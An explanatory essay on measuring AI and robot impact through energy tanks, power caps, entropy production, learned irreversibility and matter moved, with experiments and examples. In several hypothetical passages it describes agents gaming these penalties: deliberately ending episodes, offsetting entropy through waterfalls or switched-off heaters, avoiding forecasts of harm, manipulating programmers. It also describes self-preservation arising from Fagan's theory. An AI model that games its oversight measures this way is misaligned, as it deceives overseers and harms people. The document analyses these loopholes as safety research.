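Engineers usually write T as ½x², where x is the tank's state. The state equation is then dx/dt = −w v / x, which is undefined when x is zero. The software therefore sets the controller's force to zero when T falls below a small threshold, unless the motion is returning energy to the tank. In Califano and colleagues' example, a constant force of 1 newton pushes a 1 kg mass without friction, and the tank starts with 1 joule. The tank is empty after 1.41 seconds, when the mass has travelled 1 metre, and the mass then coasts at 1.41 m/s.

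A designer can choose the starting budget in two ways. The first is to run the robot on its task without a limit, measure the most energy it uses, and add a small margin. The second is to set the budget below the energy that could hurt someone. The two methods can give very different budgets.

Suppose the 10 kg arm pushes a light box half a metre along a bench at 0.25 m/s, against 4 newtons of friction. Overcoming friction takes 4 × 0.5 = 2 joules and getting the arm up to speed takes 0.31 joules, so a tank of 2.5 joules is enough. If the box snags and needs 12 newtons, the tank empties after about 20 cm and the arm stops pushing, so an empty tank is a useful sign that something has gone wrong.

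But if the box slips off the bench at the start, nothing resists the robot arm, and the 2.5 joules can accelerate it to 0.7 m/s. A person's free forearm could withstand that impact, but a trapped one could absorb only 0.32 joules, about an eighth of the robot arm's energy. A smaller energy tank would protect the trapped forearm, but then the robot couldn't finish the job.

A power limit helps with this. Steady pushing takes 4 × 0.25 = 1 watt, so the designer might allow 1.2 watts. If the box slips, the arm gains at most 0.12 joules in the next tenth of a second and reaches only 0.29 m/s, which gives the controller time to detect the slip and brake. Without a brake or a separate speed limit, the arm would still reach 0.7 m/s about two seconds later.

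### Why a passive robot can still hurt someone

Some of the sharpest critics of energy tanks are roboticists who work on them. Califano and colleagues, for example, object to the common belief that passivity amounts to safety. A tank with a large starting budget satisfies the passivity condition, but the controller can still spend all of it in a fraction of a second. The tank doesn't change the controller's commands until it is nearly empty. An auditor should therefore check how low the tank gets in normal work. If the arm uses 2 joules for a job and the tank starts with 500, the tank supports the mathematical proof but does almost nothing to protect a person standing nearby.

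Even a small energy tank can store enough to move a robot arm too fast. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, calculate that 1 joule can accelerate an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg to more than 0.6 m/s, well above the 0.25 m/s they take as the recommended maximum. When they tested a 1-joule tank on a real arm, the arm jumped at the start because the stored energy came out at once, and the guiding force switched on and off repeatedly once the tank was empty. Their alternative stores no energy from earlier movements and lets the controller stiffen the arm only as fast as the current motion supplies the energy. A stationary robot then can't start by itself, so they add a small energy allowance for robots that have to. In one test it was 0.2 joules, released at 0.3 watts.

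A tank also does not prevent a steady squeeze, so the robot needs a force limit as well. If the box traps someone's hand against a wall, the arm stops. Power is force times speed, so the tank then loses no energy however hard the arm presses. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and its target is 20 cm behind the hand, it will press with 200 newtons indefinitely without using any of its budget.

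Califano and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt. In some designs, engineers add a safety routine to a passive controller, find that the routine has destroyed the passivity, and add a tank to restore it. If the routine already made the robot safe, it isn't clear what the tank adds. Some tasks can't be passive at all. Walking, for instance, needs a continuous supply of energy, so someone has to decide when to refill the tank, and the guarantee depends on how good that decision is.

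### Robots that learn on an energy budget

A robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score, is a better test of an energy limit than a robot with a hand-written controller. The trained robot may find violent solutions that nobody expected, whereas a hand-written controller uses roughly the energy its designer expects.

Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, ran two early tests in simulation. The first used a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) that could already open a door with a robot arm. They set the tank's energy budget to the most the policy had used in 100 attempts. When they disturbed the arm with an outside force, the policy's energy use kept climbing without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. In the second test, they trained agents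 to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and ended an attempt whenever the tank was empty. The agents with a tank learned more slowly but reached the same score, and those without one used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training.

In the pendulum test, an agent that could receive negative scores might have learned to empty the tank on purpose, since that would end the attempt and stop its losses. To prevent this, the researchers kept every score positive. Neither simulation included people, so the results are evidence that a budget limits energy use, but not that it prevents injuries.

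Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*. Their robot arm had to find its way through a maze by touch alone, without pressing harder than 40 newtons. Some policies also trained with an energy budget, and some with a limit on how fast they could use it. An attempt ended when the robot broke any limit that applied. The team then tested each kind of policy 300 times in simulation, under the limits it had trained with.

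| Energy limits | Runs that succeeded | Force violations | Budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | not counted |
| 8 joules | 99.3% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 joules | 91.3% | 0 | 26 |
| 8 joules and 0.7 watts | 62% | 0 | 7 |

The last policy failed 114 times but broke a limit in only 7 of those attempts. In the others it presumably never reached the exit. Its results also varied widely between training runs, so the 62% is a rough figure.

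The team next gave all the policies the same limits, 6 joules and 0.5 watts. The policy trained without energy limits now consistently broke the power limit. Adding a filter that scaled down its commands removed the violations and restored its success. The filter prevents violations by design, so the restored success is the more informative result. It means the robot had been using more power than the maze required.

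The force limit is the closest this experiment comes to measuring harm, and the evidence there is weaker. During training, force violations generally became rarer as the energy budget shrank, and they disappeared when the team added a power limit. But because breaking any limit ended the attempt, a tight energy limit may have stopped many attempts before the force could build up. In the later tests, the policy without energy limits never exceeded 40 newtons. On a real arm, it failed one of its three runs by pressing too hard at a turn, while the energy-trained policies each completed all three of theirs. With so few runs, that difference could easily be luck.

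How a robot plans its movements can matter as much as its energy budget. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared two policies in a real maze under the same power limit. One planned whole smooth paths and succeeded in 89% of runs, while the other chose each small step separately and succeeded in 60%. Near-peak contact forces were 8.5 newtons for the smooth policy and 11.2 for the step-by-step one. The energy tank interrupted the step-by-step policy so often that the robot moved hesitantly. Both policies still exceeded the power limit 2% to 3% of the time, so a software limit doesn't guarantee that measured power stays below it. The paper also notes that a fixed budget can be too conservative and reduce performance.

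*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies the same idea to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. These robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot commands, and the paper puts a shield between that model and the arm. The model proposes how stiff or yielding the arm should be, and the shield checks each proposal 250 times a second, using a tank that starts with 10 joules of energy. In a test with 1,000 proposals designed to cause trouble, about half broke the passivity condition without the shield's correction and none did with it.

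The same experiments show that a passive system can still be unsafe. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, the shielded system never broke the passivity condition, but it exceeded the force or torque limits in about nine of them. The shield therefore also includes a force monitor, which slows the arm at 15 newtons of sideways force and stops it at 25. On a real arm, the system inserted the connector in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 of 30 for a controller with an ordinary energy tank. No attempt in that comparison exceeded the force thresholds.

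In another simulation, the team deliberately gave the robot instructions for the wrong object. The robot failed the task in all 144 trials but scored 100% for safety, because handling the wrong object gently is safe by the shield's standard. That standard is reasonable if the only danger is a blow, but not if the wrong object is a live cable.

Some learning experiments limit energy for efficiency alone. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a penalty with a cap. The penalty depends on the size of the robot's commands, and its weighting has to suit each vehicle and task, whereas the cap limits the vehicle's actual power draw, in watts. In *ECO* (2026), a small humanoid trained under an energy limit walked with less than half the motor power of one trained by a standard method. These savings are little evidence of reduced harm. A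 humanoid that walks efficiently hits the ground just as hard if it falls, because the energy of the fall comes from its weight and height.

### Conditions for the proxy to work

An energy limit on a robot tracks harm when the harm comes from a blow or a push, the energy comes from a motor that the controller meters, and little happens between the motor and the injury. A blunt arm swinging at a person's chest meets all three conditions, but small changes to the workplace can mean that any one of them no longer holds.

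An arm moving slowly enough to protect a trapped forearm can still knock over a bottle of acid and injure someone. Suppose the full bottle has a mass of 1 kg, a base 10 cm wide and a centre of gravity 10 cm above the bench. To tip it over, the arm has to raise the centre of gravity by about 1.2 cm, which takes 0.12 joules. The 10 kg arm has more than twice that energy at 0.25 m/s. The scope of ISO's revised standard (2025) seems to exclude loads such as acids and molten metals, as well as places open to the public. A designer who wants to use the contact limits in those cases has to deal with the other dangers separately, perhaps by moving the bottle.

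The second condition fails when something other than the metered motor supplies the energy. If the arm nudges a 10 kg casting off a shelf 1 metre above someone's foot, the casting lands with 98 joules, nearly nine times the energy of the arm's fast blow, but the tank records only the energy of the nudge. A gripper that runs on compressed air has the same problem if the software meters only the electric motors. The energy log looks normal in both cases, so a designer has to list every raised load, spring and air line within the robot's reach.

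The third condition fails when the arm sets off another machine. Pressing a start button with 5 newtons over 3 millimetres takes 0.015 joules, about a twentieth of the energy of the slow arm, and the button may close a hydraulic press on someone's hand. A budget too small for the arm to press the button would also rule out almost all useful work. A guard that keeps the press open while a hand is inside would prevent the injury, whoever or whatever presses the button.

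## Entropy production as a measure of impact

An energy tank counts the energy a robot uses to push a start button, but not the energy used by the machine the button starts. To include the rest, a designer could penalize the agent for all the extra entropy its actions cause, wherever that happens. Someone suggested this in 2022 in a LessWrong thread for beginners, *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*. After watching Yudkowsky's cauldron talk, they asked why the impact penalty couldn't be the additional energy used, or entropy created, because of the agent. This seemed harder to get around than the penalties in the talk. The reply called it a "Good idea" but raised two objections, one "funny-but-interesting" and the other fatal.

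### Points for putting out the stars

Write S for the entropy the world produces if the agent carries out its plan, and S₀ for the entropy it produces under the null action. V is the task value and λ the weight, as before. The simplest penalty is two-sided:

score = V − λ (S − S₀)

An agent loses points for causing extra entropy and gains them for preventing it. The objection is that nearly all the available points come from prevention. The Sun produces about 6.6 × 10^22 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, because its heat leaves a surface at 5,800 kelvin. According to the reply, if λ is large enough to stop the agent from doing bad things, it is also large enough to make the agent drop everything else and rush to turn off the stars.

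No present agent can do that, but a power grid gives an agent the same incentive. A grid that delivers 10 gigawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat at about 300 kelvin, produces 1.2 × 10^11 joules per kelvin of entropy in an hour. If the task is worth 1 point, the designer has to set λ below 8.3 × 10^-12 points per unit of entropy to make an hour's blackout worth less than the task. At that weight, burning the tonne of timber in the workshop, which produces about 53 million joules per kelvin, lowers the agent's score by less than a two-thousandth of a point, so no single λ both deters the fire and leaves the blackout unattractive.

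Leaving out the baseline S₀ doesn't change the ranking of plans, because the agent can't affect S₀ and subtracting it shifts every plan's score by the same constant. For much the same reason, the paperclip maker that was penalized for all the free energy used in the universe had an incentive to interfere with other people.

A one-sided penalty charges for extra entropy and pays nothing for a saving:

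score = V − λ max(0, S − S₀)

The baseline matters here because it sets where the penalty begins. The reply puts "what would happen if you did nothing" in scare quotes because its writer suspects that defining it requires subjective choices that match the ones people would make. If the forecast for the grid is 1% too high, the agent can burn 22 tonnes of timber in that hour without penalty.

Stephen Fowler proposes a cap instead, in a short LessWrong post, *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*. The problem is one of Yudkowsky's: how to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without anything weird or disruptive happening. Fowler would require the predicted entropy production per second in the agent's region, σ, to stay close to its value under the null action, σ₀:

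|σ − σ₀| ≤ δ

This rules out large decreases in σ as well as large increases. Suppose δ is 10 joules per kelvin per second, which corresponds to 3 kilowatts of extra electricity turning into heat. The agent can boil a kettle, but it can't black out a grid in its region, which would lower σ by 33 million, or burn the tonne of timber in an hour, which would raise σ by about 15,000. Because the cap applies to a rate, however, it could burn the same tonne in a stove over two months.

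Fowler conjectures that economically useful work needs much less entropy production than an existential disaster does. That is plausible if the disaster means tearing up the planet for raw materials, but other disasters might need little power. Three kilowatts would run 150 machines as efficient as a human brain, and a litre of growing bacteria gives off only a few watts, whether or not the bacteria are dangerous.

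A commenter objected that every measure of this kind has trouble with chaos. Fowler answered that the agent only needs a reasonable approximation of the baseline, and that for any safety proposal, someone can invent a pathological environment that defeats it. The first answer seems fair for a small region, since engineers can forecast a building's heat output fairly well. The second is weaker, because an agent looking for a way around the cap might build such an environment itself.

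### Entropy offsets

The one-sided penalty compares two totals, so a saving in one place can offset extra entropy in another. Boiling a litre of water in an electric kettle produces about 1,010 joules per kelvin. An agent can offset that by switching off someone's 2-kilowatt heater for two and a half minutes. Switching off the heater earns no reward on its own, but it cancels the penalty for using the kettle. The agent's incentive to interfere is now limited to what its task requires, which is better than giving it a reason to put out the stars.

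Entropy that the world produces anyway is even more useful to the agent. The reply's term for this is "entropy offsets". Suppose a river carries a cubic metre of water a second over a 10-metre waterfall. The falling water releases 98 kilowatts, which end up as heat whether or not anyone uses them first. An agent that installs an 80%-efficient turbine gets 78 kilowatts to run its machines, and their heat ends up in the same valley, so S − S₀ stays close to zero apart from construction. In a year the agent gets about 690,000 kWh, 6,900 times the oracle's cap of 100 kWh.

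The reply considers a patch that separates "actions that are my fault" from the rest. As a first attempt, whatever would have happened under the null action is not the agent's fault. A designer could try to apply this idea by keeping a separate account for each process i:

penalty = λ × Σ max(0, Sᵢ − Sᵢ₀)

The kettle's full 1,010 joules per kelvin now count against the agent, since the heater is a different process. For the river, the machines' entropy production counts against the agent if the designer treats the waterfall and the machines as separate processes, but nothing does if the designer treats the whole valley as one. Thermodynamics doesn't define where one process ends and the next begins. Under the patch, nothing counts against the two pumping robots either, because if one hadn't done the work, the other would have.

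The reply stops there and appeals to the general pattern that patches like these tend to break, because the designer is still building an AI that runs "a search for vulnerabilities you forgot to patch". This is a judgment from experience, and how strongly it applies depends on the agent. An agent that can sign contracts and hire builders could use rivers, heaters and power stations as offsets, while a robot arm that can only choose motor commands has few offsets available.

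### A kettle and a terabyte

Entropy production fails as a measure of impact because many plans completely rearrange the world without increasing entropy much. Two simple calculations show how large the mismatch between entropy and importance can be.

The first is the kettle. Heating a mass m of water from temperature T₁ to T₂ raises its entropy by m c ln(T₂/T₁), where c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one kelvin. For a litre of water going from 20 to 100 °C, that is:

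1 × 4,186 × ln(373/293) ≈ 1,010 joules per kelvin

Electricity brings almost no entropy with it, so all of this is newly created.

The second is erasing a terabyte of data, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At the Landauer limit, erasing each bit adds k_B ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings, so the total is about 8 × 10^-11 joules per kelvin. At that rate, an agent could erase 13 trillion terabytes and produce only as much entropy as boiling one kettle. The Alignment Forum post *Do-Divergence* points out that Landauer derived this minimum by assuming the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy cannot fall. According to the post, a proof from first principles would be preferable, but the figure seems correct in practice.

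The terabyte might hold the only copy of a hospital's records. Entropy doesn't reflect this because it depends on the number of possible microscopic arrangements, which is about the same for a 1 as for a 0 on a magnetic disk. A disk full of records therefore has almost the same entropy as a disk full of random bits. Two bottles of medicine also have the same entropy before and after someone swaps their labels.

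The minimum can even be higher for a less harmful erasure. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) gives a general version of Landauer's limit, in which an erasure must export entropy of at least −k_B Σ p ln p, where each p is the probability of one possible content. This is largest when all contents are equally likely, as with random noise. Medical records have predictable patterns, and if software could compress them to a fifth of their size, the minimum for erasing them would be a fifth of that for the same amount of noise. A penalty proportional to the minimum would then be five times as large for wiping the noise.

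Entropy production also depends on how the agent does something. An ideal heat pump could bring the same litre of water to the boil with about 39,000 joules of electricity instead of 335,000, by taking the rest of the heat from the room. It would produce no entropy, but the water would scald a person just as badly.

Even the number of arrangements depends on how someone chooses to group the microscopic states. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, another Alignment Forum post, calculates entropy for coarse-grained states, where microscopic states are first sorted into cells. A state's entropy then depends on the size of its cell. A designer could draw the cells so that wiping the records counted as a large change, but only by deciding beforehand that the records matter.

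Real machines produce far more entropy than the minimum, but that doesn't necessarily make entropy production a good measure of impact. The figures below are based on two assumptions: an 8-watt hard drive takes 5,000 seconds to overwrite a terabyte, and a 30-watt laptop takes one second to delete an encryption key.

| Action | Entropy produced, in joules per kelvin |
|---|---|
| Boil a litre of water in an electric kettle | 1,010 |
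| Overwrite a terabyte on the hard drive | about 130 |
| Delete the only key to an encrypted terabyte | about 0.1 |
| Break a 1 kg vase by dropping it 1 metre | about 0.03 |
| Erase a terabyte at the Landauer limit | 0.00000000008 |

The drive produces over a trillion times the minimum entropy, so a meter could detect it. But it produces the same amount when it overwrites junk, and a more efficient drive would produce less while destroying just as much data. Deleting the encryption key makes the whole terabyte unreadable and produces less than a thousandth of the entropy that overwriting it would. An auditor who had only a record of the building's heat would miss the loss of the files, even though the same record would show someone boiling water for tea.

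### Learning which changes can't be undone

Nobody seems to have trained an agent with a penalty on its physical entropy production. In the closest experiment, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (*Learning the Arrow of Time*, 2019) trained a neural network to recognise changes that normally happen in only one direction. A vase breaks but doesn't reassemble itself, so a state with more broken vases probably comes later. The network gives each state of a simulated world a number, h, that should rise as time passes.

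The training data are records of an agent moving at random. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, let Δh = h(s′) − h(s). The training looks for the h that maximises the average of

Δh − c (Δh)²

The first term rewards any rise in h. The second, with weight c, penalizes every change in h, which keeps h from growing without limit. If a fraction p of all moves between two states go forward and the rest go back, the best difference in h between those states is (2p − 1)/(2c). When c is ½, the difference is 1 if every move goes forward, 0.5 if three quarters do, and 0 if the two directions are equally common.

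Rahaman and colleagues then subtract a penalty from the agent's reward r at each step:

r − β max(0, Δh)

This is a one-sided penalty weighted by β. It applies to each step separately, so a later repair can't offset earlier damage. It also doesn't need a null action, because it compares each state with the one just before. But it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of the team's simulations, an agent waters a field of tomato plants that lose 2% of their moisture at every step. As the plants dry out, h rises, even though the agent has done nothing to them. When the agent waters a plant, h falls by close to the amount of moisture the plant gains.

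The main test for side effects used a 7 × 7 grid with vases on about half the squares. Walking onto a vase destroyed it. After the network was trained on 4,096 random walks of 128 steps each, h jumped by roughly the same amount whenever a vase broke and otherwise stayed level as the agent moved. The training did not identify vases or label breaking them as bad.

The team then trained an agent to reach a goal square within 30 steps. It earned 1 point for each step toward the goal and lost 1 for each step away. It also lost 0.1 points for every step it took, and 10 if it ran out of time. A second agent had the same rewards but also lost 4 points whenever h jumped. It broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often. Some of that drop in success was unavoidable, since the team hadn't checked that every layout had a path without vases.

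In Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box hit a wall. Such a push is usually a mistake, but sometimes the puzzle requires it. The penalty would also apply to these necessary pushes, because h indicates only that a move is hard to reverse.

### Where the learned number and physical entropy part ways

Physics also links entropy to the direction of time. If a microscopic process goes forward three times as often as it goes back, it produces k_B ln 3 of entropy, or about 1.5 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, each time it goes forward. For a process that never reverses, the formula gives infinity, while the difference in h is at most 1/2c. This learned difference has no physical unit, and its size depends on c, how the designer describes the world and what the random agent happened to do.

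Rahaman and colleagues did find one case in which the two agree. They simulated particles moving at random in a bowl-shaped landscape, where free energy provably only falls. The average of −h fell along nearly the same curve. The team chose the scale and starting point that gave the best fit, so the result shows that the curves have similar shapes, not that their values match in joules.

Elsewhere the two can differ widely, sometimes in h's favor. To see what would distract the network, the team added random noise to the picture of the vase world. In another test, they added a clock. The table compares the results with the entropy that real objects of the same kind would produce.

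| Event | Physical entropy | Learned h |
|---|---|---|
| A vase breaks | about 0.03 joules per kelvin | jumps |
| A 100-watt television shows static for a second | about 0.3 joules per kelvin | fluctuates, with no steady rise |
| A clock ticks | almost none | rises |

By a physical measure, a second of static is as bad as ten broken vases. The learned measure excludes static, as most people would, but counts the passing of time as damage. The jumps in the score from broken vases were still mostly visible above the steady rise from the clock. A designer can test whether a measure counts time as damage by leaving the agent idle and checking whether its penalty grows.

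It also matters that the training data comes from a random agent. If the records came from someone who repairs pottery, broken vases would tend to come before whole ones, and h would fall when a vase broke. Rahaman and colleagues call such behaviour "demonic", after the imaginary demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used to challenge the second law. Random behaviour avoids this problem but explores poorly. An agent that presses keys at random will almost never type a working command to delete a database, so nothing in the data would make h jump when a trained agent does it. Two states with no path between them in the data can even have the same h.

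The method also needs a world with friction or some other one-way process. When the team simulated a car in a valley with friction, h was highest with the car at rest at the bottom. Without friction, the car kept swinging back and forth, and h was nearly flat. Swapping the labels on two medicine bottles is as reversible as the frictionless car's swing, so the swap would not show up in h or in physical entropy.

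Later researchers kept the idea of reversibility but mostly moved away from entropy. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person labels states as reversible or irreversible when the agent requests help. A binary search finds the first irreversible state, so about ten labels are enough for a run of 1,000 steps. Any step into an irreversible state then receives slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward. This is stricter than subtracting β, since no single reward can make up for it. A robot cook under this rule would receive that low reward for cracking an egg, unless the person labelling the states chose not to count a broken egg as irreversible.

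*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier state after a bad step. In two benchmark environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% and earned roughly 55% to 66% more reward than a standard learning method. Most of the benefit came from the rollback. Without it, the part that estimates which states normally come first made the results worse. A robot that has broken a vase can't restore a saved state as a program can, and the paper leaves real-world equivalents of rollback to future work.

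A more recent paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tests directly whether comparing the two directions of time helps detect when an agent's surroundings no longer match its training. The researchers trained one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards to the previous one, and used the difference between the models' log-probabilities as a warning signal. In six environments, this detector gave an abnormal step a higher score than a normal one about 96% of the time. But a detector with only the forward model did about as well on that test and gave its warning sooner, and the researchers recommend using it instead. This shows that a method based on irreversibility can easily seem useful when ordinary prediction works about as well. It doesn't refute the vase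 result, because the study wasn't about side effects. Mittag and colleagues also state that their signal doesn't measure thermodynamic entropy production.

### A physical theory of safe intelligence

Fagan, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, returns to physical entropy and tries to build a general theory on it. In a paper that also covers consciousness, quantum measurement and gravity, Fagan seeks a notion of safety "independent of substrate, architecture, representation, or programmed semantics". If this worked, a designer could judge an AI's safety from physical measurements without knowing what its messages meant.

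The theory defines intelligence as a ratio:

intelligence = W / I

W is the agent's causal footprint, the free energy (in joules) that disappears in the world because the agent acted. I is the information the agent irreversibly processes, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By this definition, striking a match in the workshop counts as extremely intelligent, because one small decision destroys 16 billion joules of free energy. Fagan can exclude such cases by counting only the part of W that serves a goal, but then somebody has to specify the goal.

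Fagan derives two results about safety from this ratio. The first is that an agent that damages its own memory or internal models has to rebuild them, which raises I and lowers its intelligence. Intelligent systems should therefore tend to preserve themselves. At the theoretical minimum, though, this pressure is tiny. Rebuilding a terabyte takes about 5.5 × 10^12 nats, while a 1-megawatt data centre at 300 kelvin produces 2.4 × 10^26 nats of entropy every second. Self-preservation is also an odd foundation for safety, since it could lead an AI to resist being switched off. Fagan accepts that the harder cases are highly intelligent systems that succeed in preserving themselves.

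The second result concerns symbiosis, which Fagan defines as a relationship where connecting two systems lets at least one do more goal-directed work for each nat of information it preserves, and neither does less. Fagan argues that such pairs become more intelligent together, and wants AI developers to aim for this relationship between people and machines. But the definition places no condition on who chose the goals, so an AI and a person it had manipulated into working efficiently toward the AI's ends could count as symbiotic.

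The paper then proposes limits on how fast W and I may grow. I grows at a rate equal to the agent's entropy production per second divided by k_B, so at a fixed temperature, limiting that rate is equivalent to the familiar cap on the power that the agent turns into heat. Like a meter on the agent's own energy supply, this limit misses effects that the agent causes using energy from other sources.

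The limit on W is more promising, because W includes effects far from the agent. Fagan points out that flipping a single bit can trigger a large automated action. To calculate W, Fagan compares the actual world with one in which the agent is a passive object, and shows that:

W = energy the agent puts in − change in the world's stored free energy due to the agent

In the workshop fire, nearly all of W comes from the second term. If a command opens a dam, W includes the energy of the falling water. A cap on W would therefore forbid some information actions, whose effects come from a message's content or what it triggers rather than from the energy it carries.

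Measuring W requires a forecast, like any other account of downstream effects, because it covers the agent's whole future light cone. Fagan gives no value for the limit and says that the limits "are not proposed as software-level enforcement mechanisms". The paper's numerical examples use scores such as memory capacity and classification accuracy in place of W. These examples test ideas about efficient computing, not whether a cap on W would prevent harm.

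The earlier loopholes would remain even if W could be measured perfectly. W is the difference between two totals, so the agent at the waterfall can run its machines with a footprint near zero. An upper limit on W also permits any negative value, including the value for putting out the Sun. Wiping the hospital's records destroys almost no free energy, and if the hospital then has to close its wards and turn off the heating, W falls below zero.

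## Matter moved, from atoms to tonnes

Untying a 50-tonne barge takes almost no energy and produces almost no entropy, but an hour later the barge may be a kilometre downstream. A measure of matter moved would include that movement. The simplest version multiplies the mass of each thing by its distance from where it would have been under the null action, then adds up the results. The barge scores 50,000 kg × 1,000 m = 50 million kilogram-metres (kg·m), and raising the cauldron's 100 kg of water by a metre scores 100 kg·m.

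A designer can measure matter moved by counting every atom the agent affects, or only the objects it deliberately moves. The main weakness of the atomic version is that it leaves nothing out. The coarse version is easy to calculate, but under it moving a lorryload of gravel counts as far worse than moving a vial of germs.

### Every atom, compared with doing nothing

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article by Yudkowsky in an online reference work, considers the atomic version. The agent predicts where each atom would be under the null action, and a plan loses points in proportion to how far the agent expects the atoms to end up from there:

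penalty = λ × E[distance between the plan's outcome and the null action's outcome]

E is the average over all outcomes the agent considers possible. Weighting each atom by its mass gives a distance in kg·m. The cauldron's water contains about 10^28 atoms, and raising them all by a metre gives 100 kg·m. Strictly, the total is 200 kg·m, because lifting the water pushes the Earth down by a tiny distance, and the Earth's mass times that distance is also 100 kg·m. This doubling affects every plan equally, so it does no harm.

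Arbital turns to distances after rejecting a cruder measure, the number of things an action affects. That measure fails once the agent learns that every hand movement affects the Moon through gravity. The failure might not appear in testing, because an agent with a simple model of the world would link each action to only a few effects. It might learn about the other effects only when it was too capable for anyone to switch off.

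Adding up distances solves this for gravity, but not for the weather, where small nudges grow.

### How the weather saturates the measure

If a disturbance in the air doubles in size every two days, a displacement of 1 millimetre grows to 1 kilometre in 40 days. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5.1 × 10^18 kg, so shifting it by an average of 1 kilometre amounts to 5.1 × 10^21 kg·m, as much as filling 51 billion billion cauldrons. The robot can't avoid this by working carefully, because any movement of its arm stirs the air.

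If filling the cauldron is worth 1 point, λ has to be below about 2 × 10^-22 points per kg·m, or the robot will do nothing. With λ at that limit, pouring out a thousand cauldrons instead of one lowers the robot's score by a further 2 × 10^-17 points. An ordinary computer might lose this difference to rounding. Near 5.1 × 10^21, standard 64-bit floating-point numbers are about a million apart, so adding 100,000 kg·m for the flood leaves the stored total unchanged.

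The total also levels off at about 5 × 10^25 kg·m after a year or so. By then, the winds will have mixed the air so thoroughly that an average molecule is about 10,000 km from where it would have been, which is the average distance between two random points on the globe. Arbital notes that an agent that has already disturbed the weather might therefore as well cause a hurricane on purpose, or destroy a target with lightning, since those air molecules would have moved anyway.

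Deliberate changes are too cheap even below the ceiling. Suppose the wind could carry a parcel of air east or west of its expected position, with a standard deviation of σ = 1,000 km. If the agent shifts the parcel by a further distance d, its average distance from that position is roughly

0.8σ + 0.4d²/σ

This distance is 800 km if the agent does nothing, and a deliberate shift of 10 km raises it by 40 metres. The more unpredictable a system already is, the less an agent is penalised for disturbing it.

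Part of the problem comes from tracking each molecule separately. Stirring the cauldron might leave each water molecule 30 cm from where it would have been, which counts as 30 kg·m although the water looks exactly the same. A designer could instead use the earth mover's distance, which is the least mass times distance needed to turn one arrangement into the other, no matter which molecule goes where. Stirred water then scores zero, but the weather still scores far too much. If air pressure in the two worlds differs by about 1% over distances of about 1,000 km, the earth mover's distance is more than 10^22 kg·m.

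### Counting only what the agent can foresee

The usual fix is to ignore changes that the agent can't predict. Armstrong's method, described earlier, does this by comparing probabilities before taking the difference. Naiff and Goel also argue that an agent should consider only its predictable impact. In their example, lifting a finger now could have the enormous but unpredictable effect of changing who is born, by altering the weather and delaying a conception by a few seconds.

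For atoms, the simplest version compares the average predicted position of each atom with and without the agent's action. A sneeze shifts the air in no predictable direction, so it scores about zero, while the cauldron still scores 100. But an agent can easily cheat this version. Suppose a robot tosses a coin and moves a 1-tonne crate 10 metres to the left for heads or 10 metres to the right for tails. The crate's average predicted position stays the same, so the measure is zero, even though the crate is certain to move 10 metres. Comparing the probabilities of all the crate's possible positions would detect the move, because the crate never stays where it was.

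Arbital objects that the repair confuses what the agent knows with what happens in the world. It asks whether the agent may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill one person in a town of a million. If the rule ignores any change with a probability below 1%, the death doesn't count, because each person's risk is only one in a million. If the rule adds up all the risks, the expected death counts in full. Under either rule, though, the agent has a reason not to find out what its plans will do, since effects it never predicts aren't counted against it. An auditor could check whether an agent makes fewer or vaguer forecasts for its riskier plans.

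Some foreseeable changes are huge but unimportant, because mass has little to do with what people care about. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10^24 kg, so moving it a millimetre counts as 6 × 10^21 kg·m. Everyone alive has a combined mass of roughly 4 × 10^11 kg, so carrying them all a kilometre away would count as only 4 × 10^14 kg·m. By this measure, moving the Earth a millimetre matters 15 million times as much. A billion years is probably too long for anyone to predict orbits that precisely, but the argument works equally well for a shorter period.

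### No atoms, and a reason to hold things still

The atomic measure also relies on the agent continuing to believe in atoms. Arbital warns that the measure could drop to zero once the agent decides that there are no atoms, only quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Restating the measure in terms of quarks could also change the size of the penalty. The cauldron's water has 18 times as many quarks as atoms, so a rule that counts particles equally would make the penalty for the same lift 18 times larger. A rule that weights each quark by its own mass would make the penalty about a hundred times smaller, because quarks' own masses make up only about 1% of a proton's mass.

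The designer needs a distance that gives sensible answers in any model the agent might adopt, including quantum fields, chess moves or a coarse grid of blocks. Arbital supposes for the sake of argument that such a distance exists, but notes that this already sounds far from trivial. A battery meter avoids this difficulty because its reading doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about physics.

Even with a perfect measure of distance, an agent can lower its score by keeping things where they would have been. Some of this is offsetting, as with entropy. For example, an AI that cures cancer might arrange enough other deaths to keep the annual total the same. Arbital also describes an AI that alters its programmers to behave as they would have if it had done nothing, and one that spreads across galaxies to hold everything else in its expected place.

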